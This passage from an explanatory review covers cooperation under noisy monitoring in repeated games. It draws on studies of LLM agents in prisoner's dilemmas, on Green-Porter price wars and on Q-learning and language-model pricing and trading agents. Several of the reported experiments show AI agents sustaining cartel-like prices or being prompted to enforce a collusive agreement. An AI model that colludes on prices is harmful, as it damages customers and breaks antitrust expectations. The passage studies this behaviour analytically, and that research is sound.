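They also simulated competition among 12 players, starting with four of each of three types. After every round of matches, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, replaced another player picked at random, until only one type remained. If all types scored the same, each would take over in a third of the runs. Without noise, aggressive players took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. With noise, the share rose in all six cases, to between 15% and 37%.

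Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran each simulation 500 times. As in the original, some populations started with eight aggressive players and two of each other type. By chance alone, aggressive players would take over in 67% of those simulations. Each cell below gives the percentage without noise, then with it.

| Model | Prompt | Aggressive takeover, equal start | Cooperative takeover, equal start | Aggressive takeover, aggressive majority |
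|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 2 → 24 | 49 → 40 | 12 → 60 |
| | Prose | 5 → 28 | 48 → 37 | 32 → 64 |
| | Refine | 23 → 29 | 39 → 41 | 59 → 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2 → 20 | 49 → 39 | 24 → 61 |
| | Prose | 24 → 40 | 47 → 28 | 65 → 77 |
| | Refine | 21 → 36 | 47 → 32 | 56 → 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 14 → 31 | 42 → 35 | 36 → 63 |
| | Prose | 19 → 36 | 43 → 29 | 60 → 70 |
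| | Refine | 27 → 32 | 40 → 37 | 62 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 2 → 14 | 53 → 47 | 22 → 52 |
| | Prose | 12 → 31 | 45 → 34 | 46 → 66 |
| | Refine | 4 → 25 | 70 → 42 | 28 → 60 |

(Neutral players, which mostly cooperated, account for the remaining takeovers.)

Noise helped aggressive players in every row, from both starting points. Their average share of takeovers rose from 13% to 29% with an equal start, and from 42% to 65% when they began as the majority. The averages with noise are close to the chance levels of 33% and 67%, so noise seems to have erased most of the advantage of cooperating without making aggression much better than the alternatives.

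The payoffs in the older experiment fit this reading. Without noise, GPT-4o's default cooperative strategies earned 0.91 more per round against a cooperative opponent than its aggressive ones did. With noise, the difference fell to 0.45. Zúñiga Bolívar reports payoffs only for games without noise. In those games, cooperative strategies earned between 2.57 and 3.00 against each other. Aggressive strategies averaged 45% to 93% of the cooperative average, and the gap was smaller with the refine prompt than with the default prompt in all four models.

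The results give no good reason to think that newer models write more noise-tolerant strategies. Averaged over the three prompts, noise reduced takeovers by cooperative players by about 6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this difference suggestive but finds that it is not statistically significant. Takeovers by aggressive players, however, rose more with the newer Claude model (17 points on average, against 12), and more with GPT-5.4 Mini than with GPT-4o (17 against 7).

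The apparent benefit of a realistic scenario didn't carry over to the newer models either. In three of the four, the prose prompt led to a larger loss of cooperative takeovers than was typical of the default, judging by either of the other prompts. The prose prompt also did worse than the default in the fourth model, GPT-5.4 Mini.

### Betrayal, retaliation and apology

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose move by move in seven tournaments against one another and ten classic strategies. This shows how a model reacts during play when a partner turns on it, which prewritten programs can't. The models also gave a written reason for each of almost 32,000 moves. OpenAI's models kept cooperating among hostile opponents, even though this badly hurt their results, while Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against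 defectors. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving and would return to cooperation even after a partner had exploited it.

The researchers introduced unpredictability through an opponent that moved at random, and in one tournament they added that opponent again at each stage. They did not flip any moves, so Claude was forgiving actual defections, which is risky, rather than accidents that a partner had tried to avoid. They ran each tournament only once.

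A different problem appears in the published reason a Gemini agent gave for defecting against generous tit-for-tat. After three rounds, the opponent had cooperated once and defected twice, and Gemini chose to defect partly because the opponent seemed likely to defect as well. But generous tit-for-tat never defects first, so both defections must have been responses to Gemini's own.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found this kind of misreading in many games. They had a 14-billion-parameter open model, which writes out its reasoning before it moves, play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured which move the model would make at that point and which type of opponent it would name.

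| Opponent | Chance of defecting before reasoning | Chance of defecting after reasoning | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% | Defect |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% | Defect |
| Moves at random | 32% | 87% | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% | Cooperate |

Reasoning made defection more likely against all four. That was an improvement against the first three, but against tit-for-tat it cut the chance of the best move from 71% to 35%. (The fifth opponent used grim trigger, where the best reply depends on whether the model has already defected.)

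Tit-for-tat had not betrayed the model in their games, but as mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook it for a player that always defects. In 95% of the rounds in which the model's final answer named the wrong opponent, it had the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also translated the model's internal activations into words. In one game, words for exploitation appeared in the translation about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before the written reasoning mentioned it.

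Part of the problem was that the model's memory covered only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the two opponents look exactly alike, so reasoning can't tell them apart without a test. The model can test an opponent by cooperating once, which loses 1 point, because a tit-for-tat partner will cooperate in the next round.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested how an agent responds to a betrayal and then an apology. Two Gemini agents played firms choosing how much to produce. Each earned 28.1 per round if both limited output to 3.75 units, and 25 if they competed normally and produced 5 units each. Once the agents had settled on 3.75, the researchers staged the betrayal by raising one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable amount while the other stayed at 3.75. The other agent raised its own output to 5. As an apology,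 the researchers then cut the first firm's output to 2.5, below the cooperative level, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

The offending firm apologized by giving up profit rather than by sending a message, much as a contrite player accepts a bad round after its own mistake. The retaliation is harder to interpret, because an agent that had simply gone back to competing would have done nearly the same thing. Against a rival producing 5.625, the most profitable output was about 4.7, and the agent earned only about 0.1 points less by producing 5.

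This was one illustrative test, and Yao and colleagues report no comparison in which the rival returned to 3.75 without apologizing, so the agent might have forgiven it anyway. Instructions may also have mattered, since the researchers told agents in another of the paper's games to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. Observing the rival clearly seems to have helped too. In larger groups where agents saw only the group's total output, they behaved erratically and did not settle into cooperation, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own profits.

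### Which results survive a change of prompt

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that results like these may depend on details that researchers treat as harmless. Ye, Cao and colleagues told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximize their payoff. When they changed only the layout of that instruction, from a paragraph to a bulleted list, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The same change altered cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation.

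Changing the format of the game's history had a much smaller effect, with most changes in cooperation below 10 points. The concern about a ten-round memory remains, though, because the test didn't vary how much of the history the agents could see.

The scale of the payoffs also affects play. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, but when Han and colleagues did this, Grok's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91%. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Between the smallest and largest scales, Gemini's rate of departure from simple rules rose from about 5% to 14%, while Grok's fell from 9% to 4%. The published range of 0.073 to 0.212 is therefore a rough indication that play often departs from such rules, and a designer shouldn't use it as a model's error rate.

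Claims about a model's character are the least reliable. Descriptions of Claude as forgiving or Gemini as ruthless apply to particular versions under particular prompts, and changing a prompt's layout can affect behavior more than switching to another company's model. Even with the same layout, the two Gemini models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested behaved markedly differently from each other.

The finding that noise weakens cooperation has stronger support. Across the two studies of written strategies, noise made aggressive strategies more likely to take over from an equal start in all 18 combinations of model and prompt, including prompts that never mentioned game theory. Human-written reciprocal strategies also cooperate less under noise. The main limitation is that both studies used the same design and a single error rate of 10%.

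The tendency to mistake retaliation for hostility is plausible but less well supported. The detailed evidence comes from one fairly small model and one prompt, and Ye and colleagues measured cooperation and payoffs, not forgiveness. A more direct test would flip a single move during live play between current models, vary the wording of the prompt, and count the rounds until cooperation returned. None of these experiments ran this test in the prisoner's dilemma.

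## Punishing on suspicion when both sides see the same noisy signal

Players who share a public signal avoid feuds over who started a fight, but they still can't tell cheating from bad luck. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines how a cartel can police itself despite this uncertainty.

### The Green and Porter price war

A few firms sell the same product. In each period, every firm privately decides how much to produce. The market price depends on their total output and on demand, which varies at random. All the firms see the price, but none sees another's output or the state of demand.

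The firms hold output down as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If the price falls below it, they all return to their ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then cut output again.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs show what this costs. Suppose the price is low 10% of the time when both sellers cooperate and 40% of the time when one cheats. Call these chances p and q. After a low price both sellers defect for T periods and get 1 each. Let X = δ + δ² + … + δ^T, which is the weight of those T periods as seen from today, and let v be a seller's average payoff from the whole arrangement. A war costs a seller v − 1 in each of its periods, so

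v = 3 − pX(v − 1).

Cheating gains 2 today and raises the chance of a war by q − p. It doesn't pay if

2 ≤ (q − p)X(v − 1).

Together, the two conditions require X to be at least 1/(q − 2p), which is 5 here. With δ at 0.9, the war must last at least eight periods to meet that requirement. The table varies the chance of a false alarm while holding δ at 0.9 and q at 40%.

| Chance of a low price when nobody cheats | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of periods at war | Average payoff |
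|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 periods | 0% | 3.00 |
| 5% | 5 periods | 20% | 2.69 |
| 10% | 8 periods | 44% | 2.32 |
| 15% | None is long enough | – | 1.00 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the sellers cooperate for ten periods on average and then fight for eight, although neither ever cheats. They also need more patience, as the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 under perfect observation to 5/6. Patience beyond that threshold hardly helps, because X must be at least 5 however patient the sellers are, which keeps v at or below 2.33. If the false-alarm rate reaches 20%, half the alarm rate under cheating, no war is long enough to deter cheating.

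If both sellers follow the rule, each can work out that a low price was bad luck and that the price war it triggers is undeserved. Both would be better off ignoring the low price. But a seller who expected low prices to be ignored would cheat at once, since cheating would then lead to nothing worse than a low price. The war has to follow the signal because the sellers have no other evidence of cheating. Once it starts, neither seller gains by staying out, just as under grim trigger.

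Both sellers would gain by agreeing to call off the price war, and the arrangement collapses if they expect to do so. A program that applies the rule without anyone reviewing it may be better at sticking to the punishment than two managers who can call each other.

### A limit on every strategy

Perhaps a cleverer rule could avoid most of the waste. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that applies to every equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect signals:

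gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The left side is the average gain per period, over the whole game, that a player would get from some deviation if it had no later consequences. The average gives later periods less weight.

The term δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of all future periods relative to the present one. It is 1 when δ is 0.5, 9 when δ is 0.9 and 99 when δ is 0.99.

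Payoff variance is how much a player's own payoff varies during play. When evidence is imperfect, only the prospect of lower future payoffs after bad signals than after good ones deters cheating. Bad signals also occur when no one cheats, so payoffs have to vary even then. If two sellers each earned 3 in every period regardless of the price, nothing would deter them from cheating.

Detectability measures how strongly the deviation changes the signals. For each signal, take its probability when everyone behaves, p, and its probability under the deviation, q. Then add up over all signals:

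p × [(p − q)/p]².

The fraction in brackets is a difference in likelihood ratios. It averages to zero across signals, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the average of its square is its variance.

Detectability is divided by p because honest players are also punished whenever the signal occurs without cheating. A punishment deters in proportion to how much cheating raises the signal's probability, but it falls on honest players as often as the signal occurs without cheating. If cheating raises the probability from 1% to 31%, detectability is about 9.1. The same 30-point rise from 50% to 80% gives a detectability of only 0.36.

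The limit depends on both variances because a deviator's expected future loss is a sum of products, one for each signal. Each product multiplies the likelihood-ratio difference by the gap between the player's future payoff after that signal and its average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed the square root of the product of the two variances, so the deterrent is close to zero if either variance is.

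The patience term is under a square root because strong incentives in one period come at the expense of incentives in others. An arrangement can make the future depend heavily on what happens in one period, but this leaves less of the future to depend on other periods. If the future counts four times as much, the arrangement can deter deviations whose gains, averaged over the game, are only twice as large. The limit also holds for private signals, and it would hold even if a neutral mediator collected all the signals and told each player what to do.

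The two-price market gives a simple example. Cheating lowers the chance of a normal price from 90% to 60% and raises the chance of a low one from 10% to 40%, so detectability is

0.9 × (0.3/0.9)² + 0.1 × (−0.3/0.1)² = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

Nearly all of it comes from the rarer signal. Now suppose that both sellers cooperate in a share c of periods and both defect in the rest. A seller who always defected would gain 2 in each cooperative period, or 2c on average. Detectability is also averaged over the game, which makes it c, and the variance of a payoff that is sometimes 3 and sometimes 1 is 4c(1 − c). With δ at 0.9 the limit becomes

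2c ≤ √(9 × c × 4c(1 − c)) = 6c√(1 − c),

so 1 − c must be at least 1/9. However they arrange it, the sellers must spend at least 11% of the game (with early periods counting for more) in mutual defection, and they average at most 2.78. The eight-period price war gave them 2.32. The limit is only a ceiling, and this example doesn't show whether any rule reaches it.

If cheating raises the chance of a low price only from 30% to 40%, detectability drops to 0.048. By the same calculation, 1 − c would then have to be above 2, which is impossible, so the sellers can't sustain any cooperation of this kind at δ = 0.9. They would need δ above about 0.954 for it to be possible at all. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, in general, when detectability is small enough compared with 1 − δ, players behave almost as if they would never meet again, whatever strategies they use. Detectability falls fast as evidence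 gets worse. Halving the gap between the two probabilities cuts it to roughly a quarter.

### When noise does not prevent cooperation

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ, an equilibrium can support any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player at least their one-shot equilibrium payoff, except combinations very close to the edge of what is feasible. This condition holds at any fixed level of noise if the players are patient enough, so noise by itself doesn't rule out cooperation.

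The result requires public signals, with a separate signal about each player that depends only on that player's action and on chance. Each player's payoff must be able to change independently of the others', so that rewards and punishments can target one player. Every deviation that always disobeys the plan must be detectable enough. No signal can be extremely rare compared with 1 − δ, because deterrence that relied on such a signal might need a harsher punishment than the game can deliver.

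The condition about separate signals explains why Green and Porter's firms do so badly. A low market price doesn't show who produced too much, so every firm has to be punished. With a separate signal about each seller, the suspected one can keep its price up for a while and let the other undercut it. In the game used here, the two sellers then get a total of 5 points per period, compared with 2 in a price war, because most of the punishment moves profit from one seller to the other instead of destroying it. A more general version of the theorem requires only that the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. A single price in a symmetric market doesn't meet even that condition, since extra output from either firm lowers it in the same way. For automated agents, a log that records who did what may therefore be more useful than a more precise measure of the joint result.

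For a prisoner's dilemma with very short periods, Sugaya and Wolitzky's necessary and sufficient conditions for near-full cooperation are far apart. Players can reach 90% of the payoff from full cooperation only if detectability divided by 1 − δ is at least 2, but the results guarantee that payoff only when the ratio is about 339 or more. Between those values, the results don't determine whether players can reach it.

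### Pricing programs that learned price wars

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) placed two learning programs in a Green and Porter market with no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. They observed price wars that nobody had designed.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible output, given the last price it observed. After each period, it moves one entry 15% of the way toward a value based on the latest result. At first it chooses outputs at random, but the frequency of random choices halves about every 173,000 periods.

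The market price was a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the two firms' total output. Each program could choose one of 15 outputs between 70 and 105 units and saw only the last price. It had no costs and used a discount factor of 0.95. Under ordinary competition each firm produces 100 units and earns 10,000 on average, while in a perfect cartel each would produce 75 and earn 11,250. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

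On average, the programs captured 76% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn. The researchers also ran versions with constant demand and versions in which each program could see the outputs directly.

| What the programs saw | Constant demand | Varying demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Only the last price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

The programs lost 4.4 points to varying demand when they could see the outputs and 13.4 points when they couldn't. The researchers attribute the difference of 8.9 points to imperfect monitoring. When they raised the number of demand levels to five, ranging from 250 to 350, the programs that saw only the price still captured 72%, and the same subtraction gives a loss of about 18 points from imperfect monitoring.

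The learned strategies varied a lot between sessions, but their average looked much like Green and Porter's rule. The programs raised output after a low price, whether a rival or weak demand had caused it. They could not run a price war of fixed length, because they remembered only one period and the low price during the war would have kept triggering another round. Instead, their response was just mild enough for the price to recover a little each period, so each response was milder than the last and the war faded out.

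The result held under several changes. Three firms captured 73% and four captured 67%. A memory of three periods reduced the figure to 65%, probably because the larger table took longer to learn.

The noise hid only some cheating, though. If both firms produce 75 units, the price is either 140 or 160. If one firm cheats by producing 95 when demand is high, the price is 140, so the other firm can't distinguish the cheating from low demand. But if the cheat produces 80, the price is 135 or 155, and neither occurs when both firms produce 75. Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit assumes that every signal can occur whatever the players do, so it doesn't apply to a market like this one.

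### Learning time, realism and missing threats

Calzolari and colleagues acknowledge that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. 500,000 periods is 57 years for sellers who change prices once an hour, but less than six days for traders who act every second. They point out that the programs began to collude long before they settled, and that firms often train such software in simulation before using it.

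Training in simulation helps only partly, because much of what a program learns is specific to its partner. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the extra profit fell from 75% to about 40%, then rose above 60% within a few thousand periods as the programs adapted. The programs in each session were also identical in design, which real competitors may not be. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level. Most differences between the agents weakened this effect, but a difference in model size alone did not.

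A more basic objection is that the price wars may not deter anything. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in a market where each could see the other's price, then switched learning off and examined the strategies. A price cut lasting one period lost money in 92% of pairs, as expected if the threat of punishment worked. But the best possible deviation, which took account of the partner's reactions, raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. In 960 pairs the partner also cut its price after a price increase, which punishment for undercutting would not explain. When the researchers paired programs with a grim-trigger partner that was ready to cooperate, 77% undercut it within four periods and set off permanent punishment.

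They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting before they found profitable deviations. Calzolari and colleagues' evidence for punishment in the noisy market comes largely from the same kind of forced, one-period deviation, so it needs the same check. There is good evidence of high profits in both markets, but much weaker evidence that threats sustain them.

Heavy noise can even produce high profits with no threat of punishment. *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) reports that learning traders in simulated markets colluded by punishing suspicious prices when noise was low. Under other conditions they colluded through a learning error the paper calls "artificial stupidity". A trader tries an aggressive order, loses money on it because of noise, and gives up on such orders before learning that they are usually profitable.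 This is consistent with Sugaya and Wolitzky, whose limit applies to players who take every profitable deviation. But noisy prices, which ought to make a cartel harder to enforce, may not protect customers from programs that learn badly.

### Language-model traders and false alarms

Experiments on language-model pricing often leave out noise. In *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, prices follow exactly from the firms' total output, so an agent can work out how much its rivals produced. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested punishment under noise in a trading market. Two traders know what an asset is worth and earn more together if both trade cautiously. Other people's random orders mix with theirs, and the traders normally see only the total.

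Tran and Yu tested whether a trader punishes by copying a running market, forcing the other trader to place a more aggressive order in the copy for one period, and comparing what happened next with the original. Language-model traders without instructions to punish showed no sign of doing so. In a separate pricing game without demand noise, only one of nine prompted agents, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

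The researchers then told trading agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to keep to an agreed order size and to punish violations. When the agents could see each other's orders, a violation raised the other agent's order by 0.34 per unit of the asset's value. When they could see only total orders, the increase was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, and cheating was profitable.

The second group punished often, but mostly at the wrong times. A trader punished if the last period's total exceeded the agreed amount by more than one standard deviation of the noise. Even if both traders comply, noise produces such a total about one time in six. The pair ended up trading at a combined rate of 0.97 per unit of value, well above the agreed 0.70.

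A stricter trigger would reduce false alarms but miss more cheating, and the signal is too noisy for any trigger to work well. The most profitable deviation from a full cartel in this market shifts the total by only 0.27 standard deviations per unit of value, a detectability of about 0.08. The rule failed in the test even though the agreed orders were smaller than a cartel's, which made cheating easier to detect. The rule also looked back only one period, so a punishment could raise total orders enough to trigger the next one.

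## When each side sees a different signal

The traders in Tran and Yu's market saw the same total orders, so each could work out when the other would punish. Suppose instead that sellers A and B each see only their own sales. If the rival holds its price, a seller's sales look normal 90% of the time and bad 10% of the time. If the rival undercuts, the percentages are reversed. The two sellers' errors are independent. Each seller plans to hold a high price until its own sales look bad, then start a price war.

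After the first round, A gets a bad reading. A knows B's plan, so it concludes that B held its price and that the reading is a false alarm. If the signal were public, A would also know that B was about to fight, so A's best reply would be to fight too. But each side sees its own signal, and A held its own price, so B has probably seen normal sales and will keep cooperating. If A starts a price war, B will take it for an unprovoked attack.

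A therefore does better to ignore the reading, but if A ignores bad readings, B can undercut it without consequences. A puts the chance that B saw normal sales at 90% whether its own reading was good or bad. It faces the same situation either way, so it can't strictly prefer to cooperate after a good reading and start a price war after a bad one. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the economist Hitoshi Matsushima. When private signals are independent and the rival's plan is predictable, a player will respond to its signals only if it is indifferent between doing so and not.

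The problem eases if the errors are correlated. If weak demand hurts both sellers at once, A can infer from a bad reading that B probably got one too. Randomizing can also help, because a seller can then use a bad reading to infer something about which plan its rival is following.

### The electronic mail game

The two sides could try telling each other what they know and confirming that the message arrived. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, shows how this can fail. In a simplified version, companies A and B each decide whether to switch to a new production plan. Staying with the old plan pays 0. Switching pays 2 if demand is high and the other company also switches. Otherwise it loses 4, so switching is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds.

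Only A can see demand, which is normal with probability 0.51 and high with probability 0.49. These two probabilities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If demand is high, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each company sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

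If A's count is 0, demand is normal and A keeps the old plan. If B's count is 0, either demand is normal or A's first message was lost. Normal demand is about 99% likely, so B keeps it too.

If A's count is 1, demand is high but A has received no confirmation. Either A's message went missing, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case B's count is 0 and B stays. The chance that B switches is therefore below 50%, so A stays.

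If B's count is 1, B knows that demand is high and that A knows it. But B's confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's reply to it. If the confirmation was lost, A's count is 1 and A stays, so B stays too. The same reasoning applies in turn to every higher count, so in equilibrium neither company ever switches, even after 50 confirmations.

The companies lack common knowledge, in which both know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds one level. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) points out that after any finite number of levels, a higher one could still make a difference.

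Confirmations make coordination harder in this game because once a reply is possible, its absence is a reason for doubt. If A's computer sends one message and B's computer is set up never to reply, A can be 99% sure that the message arrived. Both companies can then switch in equilibrium, and they succeed in 99% of the cases in which demand is high. With a limit of ten messages, their best possible success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. With a limit of 100 it is 37%, and with no limit it is zero. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players.

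### Why people coordinate anyway

Real people would probably switch after a few confirmations. The economist Strzalecki treats the game as a classic illustration that people don't carry such chains of reasoning to the end. *Experience from a Course in Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1999) describes a related 100-period game that Rubinstein's own students considered, in which a player who reasons backward from the last period would stop at once. About 10% of the students stopped immediately and 49% never stopped, though no money was at stake.

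A company also loses very little by ignoring the argument. Suppose both companies switch once their own count reaches 3. When demand is high, both switch 95% of the time, and A switches alone about 1% of the time. A's average payoff is then 1.86 out of a possible 2. The rule is not an equilibrium, because A would do better to stay when its count is exactly 3, but waiting for one more confirmation would raise its average by only 0.02. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program that optimizes its threshold might find it. B would then gain by raising its own threshold, and cooperation could break down one confirmation at a time.

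Public announcements still work better than private messages. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), participants learned about the payoffs from a risky joint choice in several ways. More participants attempted the joint choice after a loudspeaker announcement than after a messenger had informed both partners or each had learned separately.

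De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied what people infer from such events. Participants watched videos in which, for example, two security guards saw a coffee spill, then judged whether a chain of beliefs 18 levels deep was justified. When the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% agreed that it was. When each guard watched from hiding, 17.5% still agreed, though nobody should have. People seem to treat a visible public event as common knowledge without working through the levels, and they sometimes make the same inference about an event that wasn't public.

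*Beyond unison* describes a condition weaker than common knowledge, called common p-belief, under which everyone believes something with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. If p is close to 1, equilibrium behavior can be nearly the same as under common knowledge. Suppose A and B both check a noticeboard, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing a notice. A company that reads the notice can be 99% sure that the other did too, so both can switch. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, a company waiting for a reply always faces a chance close to 50% that its last message was lost.

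### Strategies that don't depend on what the other side saw

Private signals do less harm when a player's best move doesn't depend on what the other player has seen. Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found strategies with this property. They proved that if players are patient and private signals are accurate enough, players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each at least what it could guarantee itself.

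A simple program of this kind has two states. In the friendly state, seller B cooperates, and after a bad reading it switches to the hostile state with probability β. In the hostile state, it defects, and after a good reading it switches to the friendly state with probability γ. All other readings leave its state unchanged. Seller A runs the same program.

Let e be the chance of a wrong reading, and let W be how much more A's future is worth today if B will be friendly next round. Defecting against a friendly B gains A 2 points now and raises the chance of a bad reading by 1 − 2e. Cooperating with a hostile B costs A 1 point and raises the chance of a good reading by the same amount. A is indifferent in both cases if

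2 = (1 − 2e)βW and 1 = (1 − 2e)γW.

With 5% errors and δ at 0.9, W is 16.5, so β is about 13% and γ about 7%. A then earns the same by cooperating as by defecting, whatever it has seen and whatever state B is in. It therefore gains nothing by departing from its program, and neither does B. Game theorists call such an equilibrium belief-free because neither player ever needs to work out what the other has seen, as *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) explains.

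If both start out friendly, each averages 3 − 2e/(1 − 2e).

| Chance of a wrong reading | Average payoff | Lowest workable δ | β when δ = 0.9 | γ when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 0.51 | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 2.89 | 0.55 | 13% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.75 | 0.61 | 17% | 9% |
| 20% | 2.33 | 0.77 | 37% | 19% |

Above an error rate of about 29%, this program fails however patient the players are.

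These good results depend on tuning β and γ to the exact discount factor. Suppose B's program is tuned for an A whose δ is 0.9. If A's δ is actually 0.95, A strictly prefers to cooperate in every round, even when its own program calls for punishment. Once A stops punishing, B gains by defecting. If A's δ is 0.85, A defects in every round. Firms rarely know each other's patience that precisely, or how long their dealings will last. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that if private signals are independent and a strategy must remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor, the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

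Indifference also makes these strategies unstable. A variant that never punishes earns just as much against the original program, so a population can drift into leniency, as it did in Nowak's simulations. Heller shows in *Instability of belief-free equilibria* that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) found in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria can't support the full range of cooperative payoffs, even as noise disappears. Theorists have since supported that full range with more complicated strategies.

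People cooperate more than this theory would suggest. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect, public and private signals in the laboratory. Participants sustained cooperation under all three, and they were more lenient when signals were noisy. In another experiment, *Private Monitoring Revisited*, public signals produced more cooperation than private ones only when the benefit of cooperating was small relative to its cost. Private signals may therefore reduce cooperation most where the incentive to cooperate is already weak.

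### Reporting what each side saw

Sellers who can talk could announce their readings. Everyone hears the announcements, so sellers can base punishments on them without guessing what others saw. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) and *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) proved that such reports can support cooperation between patient players.

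Honest reports are hard to get. If A's report of bad sales starts a price war, A loses by reporting and will keep quiet. If the report instead obliges B to hold its price while A undercuts, A earns 5 rather than 3 and so has an incentive to invent bad sales.

Kandori and Matsushima's solution is to make each player's future payoff independent of its own report. With three sellers, B's report can move profit from C to A while leaving B's profit unchanged, so B has no reason to lie. This works only if cheating by C affects B's sales differently than cheating by A does. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) explains that, in general, for any two players, the other players' signals must reveal when either one cheats and which one it was. The signals can be quite noisy if they meet this condition and the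 players are patient enough.

With only two sellers, there is no third party to receive the profit, so false alarms destroy some of it, as in Green and Porter's price wars. Compte reduces this loss by having players delay their reports, and shows that two players can almost always come close to the efficient outcome.

If a player does equally well by lying or telling the truth, a small side benefit could lead it to lie. McLean and colleagues therefore look for equilibria in which every meaningful deviation, in action or in message, lowers the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. This is possible when the players' reports are related closely enough to be checked against each other. For example, if two sellers' sales usually rise and fall together, a seller who keeps reporting bad sales when the other does not will stand out.

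The timing and channel of reports matter too. Aoyagi (2005) notes that the early models have players report publicly and simultaneously. If agents report in turn, the second can adjust its report to match the first, and if they report over separate channels, one agent can tell two others different things. An effective reporting system among sellers harms their customers, and Aoyagi mentions antitrust cases against trade associations through which rival companies exchanged information.

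### Shared logs and trust in the record

Automated agents can also read the same log. If a neutral party keeps it, the agents don't have to report honestly about each other. The nearest theoretical equivalent is a mediator who collects and sends messages, and Tomala's *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* proves that cooperation is possible with such a mediator. McLean and colleagues note that Tomala's conditions are weaker than theirs, partly because a mediator can do more than open discussion.

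A shared log stops one mistaken entry from starting a cycle of retaliation, though it doesn't remove noise. Suppose the log wrongly shows that B missed a delivery. B can read the entry, so it knows that A is entitled to retaliate. Under contrite tit-for-tat, B accepts one round of punishment, and then both return to cooperation. This strategy fails when the players' records differ.

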